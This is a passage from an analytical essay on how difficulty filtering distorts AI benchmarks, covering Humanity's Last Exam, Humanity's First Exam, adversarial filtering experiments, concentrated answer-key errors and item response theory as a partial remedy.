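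"Humanity's Last Exam" also warns that small gains near zero are not strong evidence of progress. A model could move from GPT-4o's 2.7% to 4.8% by guessing more evenly among the options, without knowing any more about the subjects. With 2,500 questions, the margin of error on GPT-4o's score is only 0.6 points, so this 2.1-point rise could be statistically significant and still be weak evidence of progress.

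These re-test scores are far below the 20% that Beta(2, 2) would give after six failed attempts. Most of the failures may have been interactions, or the filter models may have been weak on the candidate questions from the start. A low success rate in the pool produces a low re-test score under any assumption about consistency, so separating the two explanations would require each model's score on the questions before filtering.

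The published totals also show no clear penalty on the filter models. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that was not on the panel, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, while o1, which was, scored 8.0% on the full set. The margins of error overlap, and the question sets differ somewhat. A penalty would also be hard to see when both scores are so close to zero.

Later models score above that range. GPT-5 scored 25.3%, Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports 48.4% for Gemini 3, and systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)* puts Claude Fable 5 at about 53% by mid-2026. Lucky guesses matter much less at that level, but the choice of questions still reflects what the original panel got wrong.

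### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google researchers published a benchmark whose filter lets chance failures through much more easily. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to measure whether models can reliably do elementary tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They began with 500 trial prompts from social media, public lists of model failures and elementary reasoning exams. They sorted these by the skill required into 23 narrow sub-abilities, then wrote new questions, called seeds, for those sub-abilities.

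Each seed had to test one sub-ability and be easy to explain, solvable without expert knowledge, and surprising when a strong model failed it. Five models also attempted each seed four times, and at least one attempt had to contain an error. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The team applied this error requirement in May and June 2026, and 321 seeds met all the criteria.

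A question needs only one error in twenty attempts to pass the filter, so questions that the models almost always solve can pass by chance. If every model solves a question 98% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of twenty correct answers is 0.98^20, or 67%, so the question passes 33% of the time. A question solved 99% of the time passes 18% of the time, and one solved 90% of the time passes 88% of the time.

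Such a rule can discard many items while barely changing the average difficulty. Suppose each candidate seed has the same success rate for all five models, and these rates follow Beta(19, 1), with a mean of 95%. The filter would remove 49% of the seeds, but the average success rate on the rest would be 92.6%. High scores on the finished benchmark are therefore not evidence that the filter malfunctioned.

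The finished benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family consists of a seed and three variations with different wording, objects or layout. For each seed in the final set, at least three of four human raters had answered correctly, and the raters' average accuracy was 90.8%.

Of the 18 models Kelly and colleagues tested, the five best answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%, on a stricter measure that counts a family only if a model answers all four prompts correctly on each of four attempts. Yet all five scored 100% on the lenient version, which requires only that a model solve the family within four attempts.

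OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try. If its errors were spread evenly and independently over all the prompts, it would get all sixteen answers right in only 0.978^16, or 70%, of families. It did so in 92.4%, so its errors must cluster in a small number of families, as lasting weaknesses would. A lasting failure here means a persistently lower success rate, even if the model sometimes succeeds, as it does in these families.

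Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) breaks this down further, with 31% of all wrong answers involving a misjudged position, direction or path in an image and 23% involving a wrong count of objects. Images accompany 316 of the 544 prompts, or 58%, so a prompt with an image produced on average at least about twice as many errors as one without. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual tasks than with text and symbols. This is further evidence of lasting failure, because extra reasoning should help a model correct chance errors.

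Errors probably do cluster in vision, but the benchmark's selection rule makes the clustering look stronger than it would be in a random sample of simple questions. The 73% therefore doesn't estimate how often models' everyday mistakes are visual. The filter kept a seed only if at least one of five models failed it, so it kept more questions on whatever those models found difficult. The writers also started from failures people had shared online, and a model that can't count mugs in a photograph makes a better post than one that gets a sum wrong.

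The 136 families cover only 20 of the original 23 sub-abilities. One of the three with no items is structural analogical reasoning, which asks a model to see that A is to B as C is to D. Kelly and colleagues describe the 321 seeds as coming from across the 23 sub-abilities, which suggests that the three were lost after the test on the five models. Whenever they were lost, the published scores do not measure how reliably models handle such analogies, and a high total should not count as evidence that they handle them well.

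### The experiments of Phang and colleagues

In 2021, Phang and colleagues ran the founding experiment on lasting failures. They used each of 18 language models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa, as the filter model on four datasets. MNLI and SNLI test natural language inference, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA contain multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The filter was a version of AFLite, which removes items that a simple classifier can solve using a model's internal representations. They changed it so that the classifiers learned only from training data and the evaluation items did not influence the procedure.

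The design separates lasting failures from chance ones unusually well. All these models are pretrained on large amounts of text and then fine-tuned, or trained further on a specific task. For the filter, the team fine-tuned each pretrained model on a small part of the training data. For the evaluation, they started again from the pretrained model and fine-tuned it on the full training set, so the filter model and the evaluated model shared a pretrained base but not their fine-tuning. The team also averaged the results over three fine-tuning runs and three filtering runs. A chance failure in one run would not persist through the separate fine-tuning and averaging, so any remaining penalty must come from something in the pretrained base.

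Stronger filter models produced harder tests for all the models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered MNLI items, but after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa model, none scored above 45%. The rankings of the 18 models depended on which of them had served as the filter, even excluding cases in which the filter and the evaluated model had the same base.

When the evaluated model and the filter model had the same base, the evaluated model usually dropped several places in the ranking, as described earlier. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom.

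Unrelated models also seem to share some weaknesses. On three of the four datasets, the weakest models did slightly better when the filter model was stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on the same crude rules of thumb. A weak filter model keeps the items on which those rules fail, and other weak models then fail them too, sometimes scoring below chance. A strong filter model solves many of these items and removes them. If this is right, a filter can penalise models of similar strength to the filter model as well as models that share its base.

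Phang and colleagues found a clearer sign of interaction in Adversarial NLI (ANLI), for which paid writers tried to fool a model while seeing its predictions. The filter model was BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the second and third. The team fine-tuned a range of models on MNLI and SNLI and tested them on ANLI. In the later rounds, most models scored close to the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly lower.

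A score below the guessing rate is hard to explain by chance or by difficulty. A model guessing at random would get about a third of the items right, and a model whose failures were only bad luck would score higher on a re-test. To score well below a third, a model must favor particular wrong answers. The RoBERTa-Large in this test was fine-tuned differently from the copies that the writers had fooled, but it seems to have made many of the same mistakes. The evidence is narrow, since only two of the models compared had served as filter models for such datasets, and Phang and colleagues decline to draw strong conclusions from it.

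### Noise near the guessing rate

Phang and colleagues offer a less worrying explanation for the unstable rankings. A strong filter removes most of the items that any model can solve, so the models guess on much of what remains. On MNLI and SNLI, this produced the narrow range of scores mentioned earlier, in which a few lucky answers can change the order. Human annotators had also tended to disagree on the retained items, so some of the answers marked correct may have been nearly arbitrary.

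On the other two datasets, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, most models still scored far above the guessing rate after filtering, and the stronger models generally stayed ahead of the weaker ones. Their order varied with the choice of filter, but less than on MNLI and SNLI. This supports the view that noise probably accounts for much of the general reshuffling on those two datasets.

Noise does not explain the penalty on models with the same base as the filter. It pushes strong models down the rankings, because they have little room to rise, and weak models up, because they have little room to fall. Models in the middle should move up about as often as down. But Phang and colleagues found no model at any rank that rose when its own base was the filter.

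*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* provides the strongest evidence that filtering can leave rankings intact. Besides the near-perfect agreement on MMLU described earlier, it reports a Kendall's tau between the rankings of 29 models before and after filtering of 0.951 on ARC, a set of school science questions, and about 0.965 on CommonsenseQA. The ARC result is more impressive because the filter removed 69% of the questions. The models also stayed well above the guessing rate. The eleven models with published scores on the filtered MMLU ranged from 39% to 74%, so noise was much less likely to change their order than in the MNLI experiments.

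This stability follows partly from the rule that a question counts as easy only if all seven filter models solve it. Deleting the easy questions therefore removes the same number of correct answers from each filter model and cannot change how the seven rank against each other. A single-model filter is different because it removes only questions that this model solved, and other models may have failed many of them.

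Filtering does not seem to have penalized the seven filter models relative to outside models either. Llama 3.1 70B, which was on the panel, fell by 10.9 points on MMLU, and the older Llama 3 70B, which was not, fell by 11.1. Qwen2-72B, also on the panel, still came first on all three filtered datasets. SMART and the experiments of Phang and colleagues are therefore compatible. A unanimous rule with a varied panel removes mostly items that nearly every decent model solves, so the quirks of any one model affect the result far less than they do when filtering against a single model.

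### Two tests on later benchmarks

TruthfulQA, a set of questions meant to lead models to repeat common misconceptions, is an early example of a benchmark filtered with a single large language model. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, and removed most of those it answered correctly, which left 437. Using what they had learned, they then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model, making 817 in total.

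The largest GPT-3 model was less truthful on these questions than the smaller ones, and the paper became known for this finding. A penalty on the filter model would produce the same pattern, since only the largest GPT-3 model was used for filtering. But the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the largest of the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models, which come from a different developer and weren't used for filtering, was also 17% less truthful than the smallest. The 380 unfiltered questions are a useful comparison, but an imperfect one, because their writers had already practiced fooling GPT-3.

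Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a bias in the opposite direction in *JMedEthicBench*, which tests whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese. To build the benchmark, they gave 3,350 candidate requests to five models, one each from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, and kept the 1,935 that at least two of the models refused. Because refusal is the desired response, the filter kept requests that its models handled well, so any lasting interaction should give those models' families an advantage.

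To check whether the filter had biased the scores, Liu and colleagues compared 15 models from the five filter families with three models from other families (Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2). On a ten-point safety scale, the filter families averaged about 7.3 and the other three models 6.2. The advantage came entirely from the Claude and GPT families, which averaged 8.8 each. Qwen was almost level with the three models from other families, and Gemini and DeepSeek were about half a point below them. A test that treated each model as one observation found no significant difference between the two groups (p = 0.30). Liu and colleagues conclude that Claude and GPT models are probably just safer, and that the filter did not favour them.

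Three outside models are too few to support that conclusion, though it is plausible. The team's estimate of the difference has a 95% interval from 0.03 to 2.11 points, so the advantage could be almost zero or very large. The team acknowledges the low statistical power and points out that Claude Sonnet 4, the only model in both the filter and the evaluation, scored 9.06, slightly below Claude Opus 4.1 at 9.36. This comparison shows little, because Opus could be safer for other reasons and may also benefit from belonging to the same family as Sonnet.

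Another of their checks did find a family effect. Models had also helped to write the conversations that lead up to each harmful request. After adjusting for each model's average score and each question's difficulty, the team found that Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations written by Claude than on others. Gemini and Qwen models showed no clear difference. Liu and colleagues rightly treat this as evidence that models do not benefit from familiar material. It could also mean that a model is good at finding weaknesses in models from its own family. Another possibility is that the conversations written by Claude were easier for all models, and that Claude models, already close to the top of the scale, had less room to improve on them.

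### Why family weaknesses distort subject profiles

An interaction that affects only the filter model is a limited problem, because benchmark users can leave that model out and compare the rest fairly. If other models in its family share its weaknesses, leaving it out is not enough, because the test is still harder for them. If those weaknesses are concentrated in one subject, the error appears in the subject scores.

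Suppose chemistry and law each have 1,000 candidate items. The filter model, a second model from its family and a model from another family each solve 700 items per subject. The filter model gets one attempt per item, so filtering leaves 300 items in each subject. The table gives one possible breakdown of the filter model's failures.

| Why the filter model failed | Chemistry items | Law items | Success rate of its family | Success rate of the other family |
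|---|---|---|---|---|
| By chance | 60 | 60 | 90% | 90% |
| The item is hard for every model | 120 | 240 | 10% | 10% |
| The item exploits a weakness of its family | 120 | 0 | 10% | 70% |

On the retained items, the second model from the filter model's family scores 26% in both subjects, while the model from the other family scores 26% in law and 50% in chemistry. The latter appears almost twice as good at chemistry as it is at law or as the other model is at chemistry, although both models scored 70% in both subjects on the full pool. It also has weaknesses in chemistry, but mostly on the 700 items that the filter discarded.

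This error is separate from the shift in the previous section, which arose because the filter model was better at one subject than another. Here the filter model is equally accurate in both subjects and the filter removes the same number of items from each, so equal quotas would change nothing. The 24-point gap comes entirely from the 120 items that suit one family and not the other. The error also affects models differently, so no single adjustment to the chemistry score would be fair to both families.

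A panel drawn from several families should reduce the problem, but only if no family dominates it. For text-only questions, four of HLE's six filter models came from OpenAI. A question that suited OpenAI's models therefore had four chances to be filtered out, while one that suited Google's models had only one, with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The surviving questions should be somewhat harder for later OpenAI models than for equally able competitors, especially in subjects where OpenAI's models had been unusually strong for their overall ability. The published totals are not enough to confirm this. GPT-5 scored 25.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.6%, but GPT-5 may be good enough to lead despite a penalty.

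The size of this penalty depends on how many weaknesses one generation of models inherits from the last. In Phang and colleagues' experiments, the filter model and the model it penalised had the same pretrained base. Companies often release several models built on one base, and the experiments are a fairly close guide to the penalty in those cases. A successor pretrained from scratch could still share many weaknesses with the earlier model, since its training data and methods may be similar, but the 2021 experiments did not measure how many.

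## How filtering concentrates wrong answer keys

A filter model can also fail an item because the official answer is wrong. Suppose the correct answer to a chemistry question is 12, but its writer recorded 14 by mistake. A model that works out 12 is marked wrong, so the filter treats the question as hard and keeps it. An *answer-key error* is an item whose official answer is wrong or whose question has no single right answer. Filters discard many sound items but very few answer-key errors, so these errors make up a larger share of the finished benchmark than of the candidate pool.

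### How quickly errors build up

Let *e* be the share of candidate items with an answer-key error, and *p* the share of sound items that the filter model solves. If every flawed item survives, the retained items consist of a share *e* of the pool that is flawed and a share (1 - e)(1 - p) that is sound. This gives:

flawed share of retained items = e / (e + (1 - e)(1 - p))

With 1,000 candidates and e = 5%, 50 items are flawed and 950 are sound. A filter model that solves 90% of the sound items leaves 95 of them, so the 50 flawed items make up 34.5% of the benchmark. If it solves 50%, 475 sound items remain and the flawed share is 9.5%. The table gives the flawed share for other values.

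| Flawed share of the pool | Filter solves 50% of sound items | Filter solves 90% | Filter solves 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 9.2% | 50.3% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 34.5% | 84.0% |
| 10% | 18.2% | 52.6% | 91.7% |

For a panel, *p* is the share of sound items that the whole rule removes, so the strictest rules concentrate errors the most.

The assumption that flawed items always survive is a little too strong. A model may pick the wrong official answer by luck, share the writer's misconception, or have memorised the key from a published source. If it matches a wrong key with probability *q*, the flawed share becomes:

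e(1 - q) / (e(1 - q) + (1 - e)(1 - p))

With *q* = 25%, the 34.5% in the first example falls to 28.3%, but filtering still makes errors more common whenever *q* is smaller than *p*.

### Unequal score ceilings

A model that always gave the true answer would lose the marks for every item with a wrong key. If 34.5% of the chemistry items and 9.5% of the law items left after filtering had wrong keys, that model would score 65.5% in chemistry and 90.5% in law. These ceilings would differ even though the question writers made errors in 5% of the items in both subjects, because the filter model solved 90% of the sound chemistry items and only 50% of the sound law items.

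The ceilings also lower the scores of models that are far from perfect. A new model that solves 60% of the retained sound items in each subject would score 39% in chemistry and 54% in law. This gap adds to the shift in difficulty described earlier, because both lower scores in the filter model's best subjects. Quotas don't correct this either. Wrong keys also shrink the differences between models. Two models that are ten points apart on the sound chemistry items would be only 6.6 points apart on the published test.

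### Evidence from datasets with an unfiltered version

The best evidence on text comes from Phang and colleagues' experiments with 18 filter models. Five crowdworkers had labelled each evaluation item in MNLI and SNLI, and an item entered the datasets only if at least three of them agreed. Phang and colleagues compared agreement on the retained items with agreement on the full set. Agreement on the retained items fell almost steadily as the filter models got stronger. Agreement on the items removed in the first round was high whichever model did the filtering. Stronger filter models did not consistently leave fewer items, so smaller sets do not fully explain the fall.

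Low agreement doesn't prove a label is wrong. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the retained items were mislabelled, ambiguous, or difficult enough for careless people to get wrong. They suggest collecting more labels for such items and testing whether models can predict how people's answers will split. They also doubt that a panel of filter models would solve the problem, since it appeared with every filter model they tried.

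Image benchmarks allow a more direct test, because people can relabel the images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined the images in ImageNet-V2, a set of labelled photographs, that all 66 classifiers in the study got wrong. According to an independent human relabelling, 67% of these images had wrong labels. The paper had predicted 46%, using a single curve meant to describe how such selection concentrates errors. The same curve was much more accurate for questions about images, predicting the share of disputed answers among a group of models' failures to within 1.6 percentage points. In ImageNet-Hard, a published benchmark of difficult images, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers.

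AdVQA, an adversarial set of questions about images, was a clear exception. It had fewer disputed answers than the ordinary VQA v2 dataset, contrary to the paper's prediction. A filtered benchmark can evidently be cleaner than an unfiltered one if its candidate questions were better to begin with or its makers checked the remaining questions well. The formula compares a benchmark with its own candidate pool, so it doesn't predict that every filtered benchmark will have more errors than every unfiltered one.

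Software benchmarks have a similar problem, with tests in place of an answer key. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real bugs, and a fix counts as correct if it passes the tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed, which are roughly the tasks a difficulty filter would keep. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI estimated that only 5% to 10% of tasks in the whole benchmark were invalid.

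Concentration can explain only part of that difference. If filtering keeps every flawed item, the flawed share becomes *e* divided by the share of all items kept. If the 5% to 10% of tasks that Epoch AI estimated to be flawed were all among the 27.6% that OpenAI audited, they would make up 18% to 36% of the audited tasks, far below OpenAI's 59.4%. Either the two organisations also applied different standards, or one of the estimates is substantially wrong.

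The problem gets worse as models approach perfect scores. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that in four older datasets, including GSM8K's school maths problems, the share of flawed items was larger than the error rates reported for frontier models. A filter that removes the items one of those models answers correctly would keep very few sound items. The models must also match some faulty keys, since otherwise their error rates would be at least as high as the share of flawed items.

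A difficulty filter would tend to keep badly written items, even when their keys are right. *BenchMarker* (2026) estimated the difficulty of multiple-choice questions and found that those with writing flaws were harder for models. On AQUA, a set of algebra problems, questions with two or more flaws had an average difficulty of 0.24, compared with -0.25 for the rest.

### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

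In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, examined HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used human experts and its own research tools to compare the official answers and explanations with published work. It found that 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers directly conflicted with peer-reviewed literature. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported the result and the release of a smaller, vetted set, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

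One of FutureHouse's examples is a question about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element. Scientists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson would probably be a solid, may be too reactive to count as noble, and does not appear in published tables of the Earth's noble gases. Radon would be a reasonable answer, but the filter would count it as a failure and keep the question.

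FutureHouse blamed the incentive to stump models, which it thought had led to trick questions that confused even their writers. Such an incentive can raise *e* by making people write more flawed questions. The filtering effect in the formula is separate, because it concentrates whatever flaws are already there, even if every writer is careful and unpaid. Both may have affected HLE. The review process made either one harder to correct, because reviewers did not have to fully verify an explanation if doing so would take more than five minutes.

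The HLE team reported lower figures. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes two audits before release, each of 200 questions, in which students from leading US universities solved the questions in full. Organisers, question writers and auditors then discussed each suspected error until they agreed. After the first audit, the team removed or revised questions with similar faults throughout the dataset. The team estimated the final rate of expert disagreement for the public set at 15.4%. If this estimate comes from the second sample alone, its margin of error is about five percentage points.

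In response to FutureHouse, the team arranged a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions. It found about 18% disagreement when several experts considered each question, and 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Most of the difference between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% could therefore come from how many experts must disagree before a question is flagged.

The paper gives three reasons outside reviewers may flag too many questions. A single expert can miss a decades-old paper that settles the matter. Some questions draw on the writer's own laboratory work, which a literature search may not confirm. Some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible of the listed options, so a reviewer who looks for the best answer overall may wrongly flag the keyed answer.

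The first reason is convincing, and it favours several reviewers over one. The second is weaker, because an answer that no outsider can confirm is hard to use as an answer key, even if it is true. Giving question writers a chance to respond also has a drawback, since they had prizes and co-authorship at stake. If the disputed keys are wrong, even the lower figure of 18% would limit a perfectly accurate model to a score of around 82% on these questions. The team expects models to reach a "noise ceiling" on the original test and plans a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling.

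Stricter human checking can keep errors down. The GPQA Diamond subset includes only questions that two independent experts both answered correctly. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical screen to examine 165 of these questions and flagged 6 (4%) as probably mislabelled, though the screen could have missed errors that experts would find.

### HLE-Verified

The largest audit of HLE covers all 2,500 public questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted them in two stages. In the first stage, outside experts judged each question and answer, several frontier models attempted the question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. This stage verified 668 items without changes. In the second, two independent teams proposed repairs to items that seemed fixable, and a final group of experts chose between the proposals or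 combined them. This produced 1,143 revised items and left 689 uncertain.

More than 668 answers may have been right, because an item needed positive evidence to pass the first stage and doubt alone was enough to hold it back. Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the written explanation, which has no effect on scores. Others fixed formatting errors, which made up 95% of the recorded faults in question wording in computer science.

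The effect on scores better shows how many errors mattered. On the text-only questions, seven models gained between 7.8 and 11.5 percentage points overall, close to the 7 to 10 points in Zhai and colleagues' summary. On the items whose question or official answer had changed, they gained 30 to 40 points. Since scores could change only on those items, dividing the first gain by the second gives their approximate share of the text-only questions. The result is 26% for five of the seven models, and 24% and 29% for the other two. About a quarter of the text-only questions therefore seem to have had a correction that could affect scores.

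The last column of the table uses the same share to estimate how the models did on the items that were not corrected in this way.

| Model | Corrected items, before | Corrected items, after | Other items (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 50% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 52% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 48% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14% | 48% | 36% |
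| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 47% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8% | 43% | 24% |

Every model did at least as well on the corrected items as on the others, and the weaker models did much better. One would expect this if the filter had kept many of these items because their keys were wrong. An easy question with a wrong key can pass the filter, and models can solve it once the key is corrected. On the full test, the corrections broke a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max but otherwise left the seven models in the same order.

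The pattern has two other explanations. First, the "other items" include the uncertain ones, and any wrong keys among those lower every model's score. Second, models helped with the corrections. Repeated failure by strong models could prompt another expert review, and in the repair stage models proposed answers and checked the results. One published prompt has a model choose among three candidate repairs. Experts had the final say, but they were more likely to see an error if models had detected it, and a corrected key was more likely to match the models' answers. The models' involvement may account for some of the 30- to 40-point gain. Alibaba, which produced the audit, also develops Qwen, but Qwen3-Max gained about as much as its competitors, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

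Zhai and colleagues report that, among items that failed the first check, the official answer was valid for 67% in chemistry, 65% in computer science, 60% in maths, 59% in biology and medicine, and less than 30% in physics, engineering and the humanities. These figures do not rank subjects by their overall error rates, because a subject in which nearly every item passed could still have a low share of valid answers among the few that failed.

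Low validity also meant different things in different subjects. In maths, 37% of low-validity answers were definitely wrong, as were 38% in biology and medicine. In physics, engineering and the humanities, most were uncertain, and the team moved items from fields without clear standards of proof to the uncertain set instead of repairing them. Correcting items raised scores most in physics and in biology and medicine, and less in chemistry and computer science. Wrong keys had therefore probably lowered some of HLE's subject scores more than others, though gains on the corrected items alone don't show by how much.

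### What the audits can prove about filtering

None of the HLE audits examined questions that the filter had rejected. They found many disputed answers in the finished test, but did not show that filtering raised the share of such answers. Very hard questions may contain more mistakes even without filtering, because fewer people can check them. To measure the filter's effect, the same experts would have to review both kept questions and a random sample of rejected ones, without knowing which were which.

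The formula implies that a modest initial error rate could have become a large one after filtering. About 19% of the logged attempts became submissions to HLE. If every flawed question passed the filter, an error rate of 2.9% among attempts would have risen to 15.4% among submissions. This is a rough illustration, since the attempts were not all distinct questions and later reviews changed the mix again.

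Error rates can also vary widely between a benchmark's subjects without any filtering. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain errors, counting unclear questions as well as wrong keys. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions had errors, and 33 of those were wrong keys. College chemistry had 25 questions with errors, high-school chemistry had one, and nine subjects, including college physics, had none.

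Many of these errors arose when MMLU's makers copied questions from other sources. In college chemistry, for example, part of a multi-line question often ended up in the first answer option, and the last option disappeared. No model had selected these questions for difficulty, so a high error rate in HLE's chemistry or biology questions does not by itself show that the filter was responsible. Because Gema and colleagues sampled at random, their figures apply to whole subjects, unlike the validity rates in HLE-Verified.

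The errors in virology greatly affected scores. Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on all the virology questions and 93% on the sound ones, and rose from sixteenth place to first. Some other rank changes in the paper are less reliable. It reports that GPT-4 scored 91% on all 131 human sexuality questions but only 43% on the 83 sound ones in the sample. A score of 91% means about 12 wrong answers, so even if all 12 were among those 83, GPT-4 would have scored 86% on them. The two figures must come from different sets of answers or contain a mistake, and the errors in MMLU can't explain the drop.

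Filtering would greatly widen the existing differences between subjects in the share of flawed questions. Suppose a filter removes the 75% of sound questions that a model solves in both college and high-school chemistry, but keeps every flawed question. The flawed share would rise from 25% to 57% in college chemistry, and from 1% to 4% in high-school chemistry. A perfectly accurate model would then score 43% on the college questions and 96% on the high-school ones. Gema and colleagues also found cases that would weaken this effect. In professional law and formal logic, models did about as well on the flawed questions as on the sound ones, or better, possibly because they had memorised the official answers. If the filter model has memorised a wrong answer key, it would remove the flawed question too.

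## What item response theory can and cannot repair

A percentage score on a filtered benchmark depends on both the model's ability and the difficulty of the surviving items. Item response theory offers a way to separate the two. In the earlier example, the new model scored 58.5% on the retained items in subdomain A and 66.5% on those in subdomain B. If the difficulty of every retained item were known, we could calculate the ability that would produce each score. That ability is 2 in both subdomains, so the misleading eight-point gap would disappear.

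Analysts estimate each question's difficulty from many models' answers. This is called *calibration*, which here is unrelated to the accuracy of a model's stated confidence. On a filtered benchmark, its success depends largely on which answers the benchmark's makers kept and on whether other models share the filter model's weaknesses.

### Calibration step by step

Calibration starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. A cell is 1 if the model answered the item correctly, 0 if it answered incorrectly, and empty if it never attempted the item. In the simplest version of IRT, the Rasch model, every item has a discrimination of 1, so the only unknowns are one ability per model and one difficulty per item.

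Through the item response curve, any guess at these values implies a probability for each recorded answer. The product of these probabilities over all the filled cells is the *likelihood*, and the best estimates are the values that make it largest. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the answers are independent of one another, given the abilities and difficulties. Analysts usually work with the logarithm:

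log-likelihood = sum over filled cells of [answer × (ability - difficulty) - ln(1 + exp(ability - difficulty))]

In their textbook *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) derive how this sum changes with a model's ability. The sum's slope is the number of items the model got right minus the number the curve predicts, so the ability estimate rises or falls until the two match.

Joint estimation finds the models' abilities and the item values together. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the program holds the item values fixed and finds the best ability for each model, then holds the abilities fixed and finds the best values for each item, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

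Joint estimates are biased because each added model or item brings a new unknown. With only two models, the estimated gap in ability is twice the true gap, however many items they answer. Truong and Koyejo consider the bias small for benchmarks with more than 100 items, but they are discussing a fixed test that a growing number of models take. Hard benchmarks usually have fewer models than items, and adding items doesn't remove the bias in the abilities. Adding models reduces it, and with 20 models the estimated gaps are only about 5% too wide.

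Marginal estimation avoids this problem by leaving the individual abilities out at first. Analysts assume that abilities follow some distribution, often a normal curve, and average the probability of each model's answers over it:

likelihood of one model's row = ∫ P(row given ability) × p(ability) d(ability)

Marginal maximum likelihood estimation (MMLE) estimates the item parameters without estimating each test-taker's ability at the same time. *Item Parameter Estimation via MMLE/EM* explains that the method requires only the distribution of ability across test-takers. The analyst can estimate individual abilities afterwards. However, this distribution is assumed, and it may fit poorly if the models being tested form separate weak and strong clusters.

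Both methods need a convention for the scale. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities the same, so data cannot determine where zero belongs. Analysts often set the average ability of the models in the table to zero. If discrimination can vary between items, the size of a unit is arbitrary too, and analysts commonly give the abilities a standard deviation of 1.

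### Why the choice of items can cancel out

Suppose model X has an ability of 2 and model Y an ability of 1. On an item of difficulty 0, there is a 23.7% chance that only X is right and an 8.7% chance that only Y is. On an item of difficulty 2, the chances are 36.6% and 13.4%. Both times, X is about 2.7 times as likely as Y to be the only one with the right answer. For the Rasch model this ratio is the same on every item:

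P(only X right) / P(only Y right) = exp(X's ability - Y's ability)

The item's difficulty has cancelled out. Removing most of the easy items leaves fewer items for the comparison but doesn't change the expected ratio, so the estimated gap between X and Y becomes less precise but not biased. The textbook chapter *Models* calls this kind of comparison test-free and stresses that it holds only if the Rasch model fits the data.

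Cancellation also removes some of the harm from wrong answer keys, because an item that both models fail doesn't enter the ratio. If no model matched a wrong key, items with wrong keys would lower every percentage score without changing the estimated ability gaps. It would then not matter that wrong keys cap scores at different levels in different subjects. But models do match some wrong keys, and weaker models may do so more often than strong ones, which would shrink the estimated gaps.

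When items differ in discrimination, a right answer counts for more on an item that discriminates sharply. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations should mean by capability, points out that two models with the same accuracy can therefore receive different ability estimates. These estimates can still be independent of which items were in the test, but only if the analyst has good values for both the discrimination and the difficulty of each item.

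### If the discarded items remain in the data

Suppose the makers keep the discarded items and the filter model's answers to them. In the response table, the filter model's row is then complete, and the other models' rows have gaps wherever the filter model was right. These nonrandom gaps depend only on the filter model's recorded answers. Given the filter model's answer, an item's chance of surviving is 0 or 1, whatever its difficulty. The filter rule therefore multiplies the likelihood by a constant, which doesn't change the parameter values that maximize it. Analysts can calibrate as usual without modeling the selection.

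Statisticians call such data *missing at random*, a confusing name for gaps that depend only on recorded answers. *Inferring Examinee Ability When Some Item Responses Are Missing* applies this idea to educational testing to argue that correct estimates must account for why answers are missing. Mislevy and Wu (1996), in *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, cover people who skip questions, choose between them, run out of time or take adaptive tests. Adaptive tests are the closest parallel to filtering, because a computer chooses each question based on the person's earlier answers, and those answers stay in the data.

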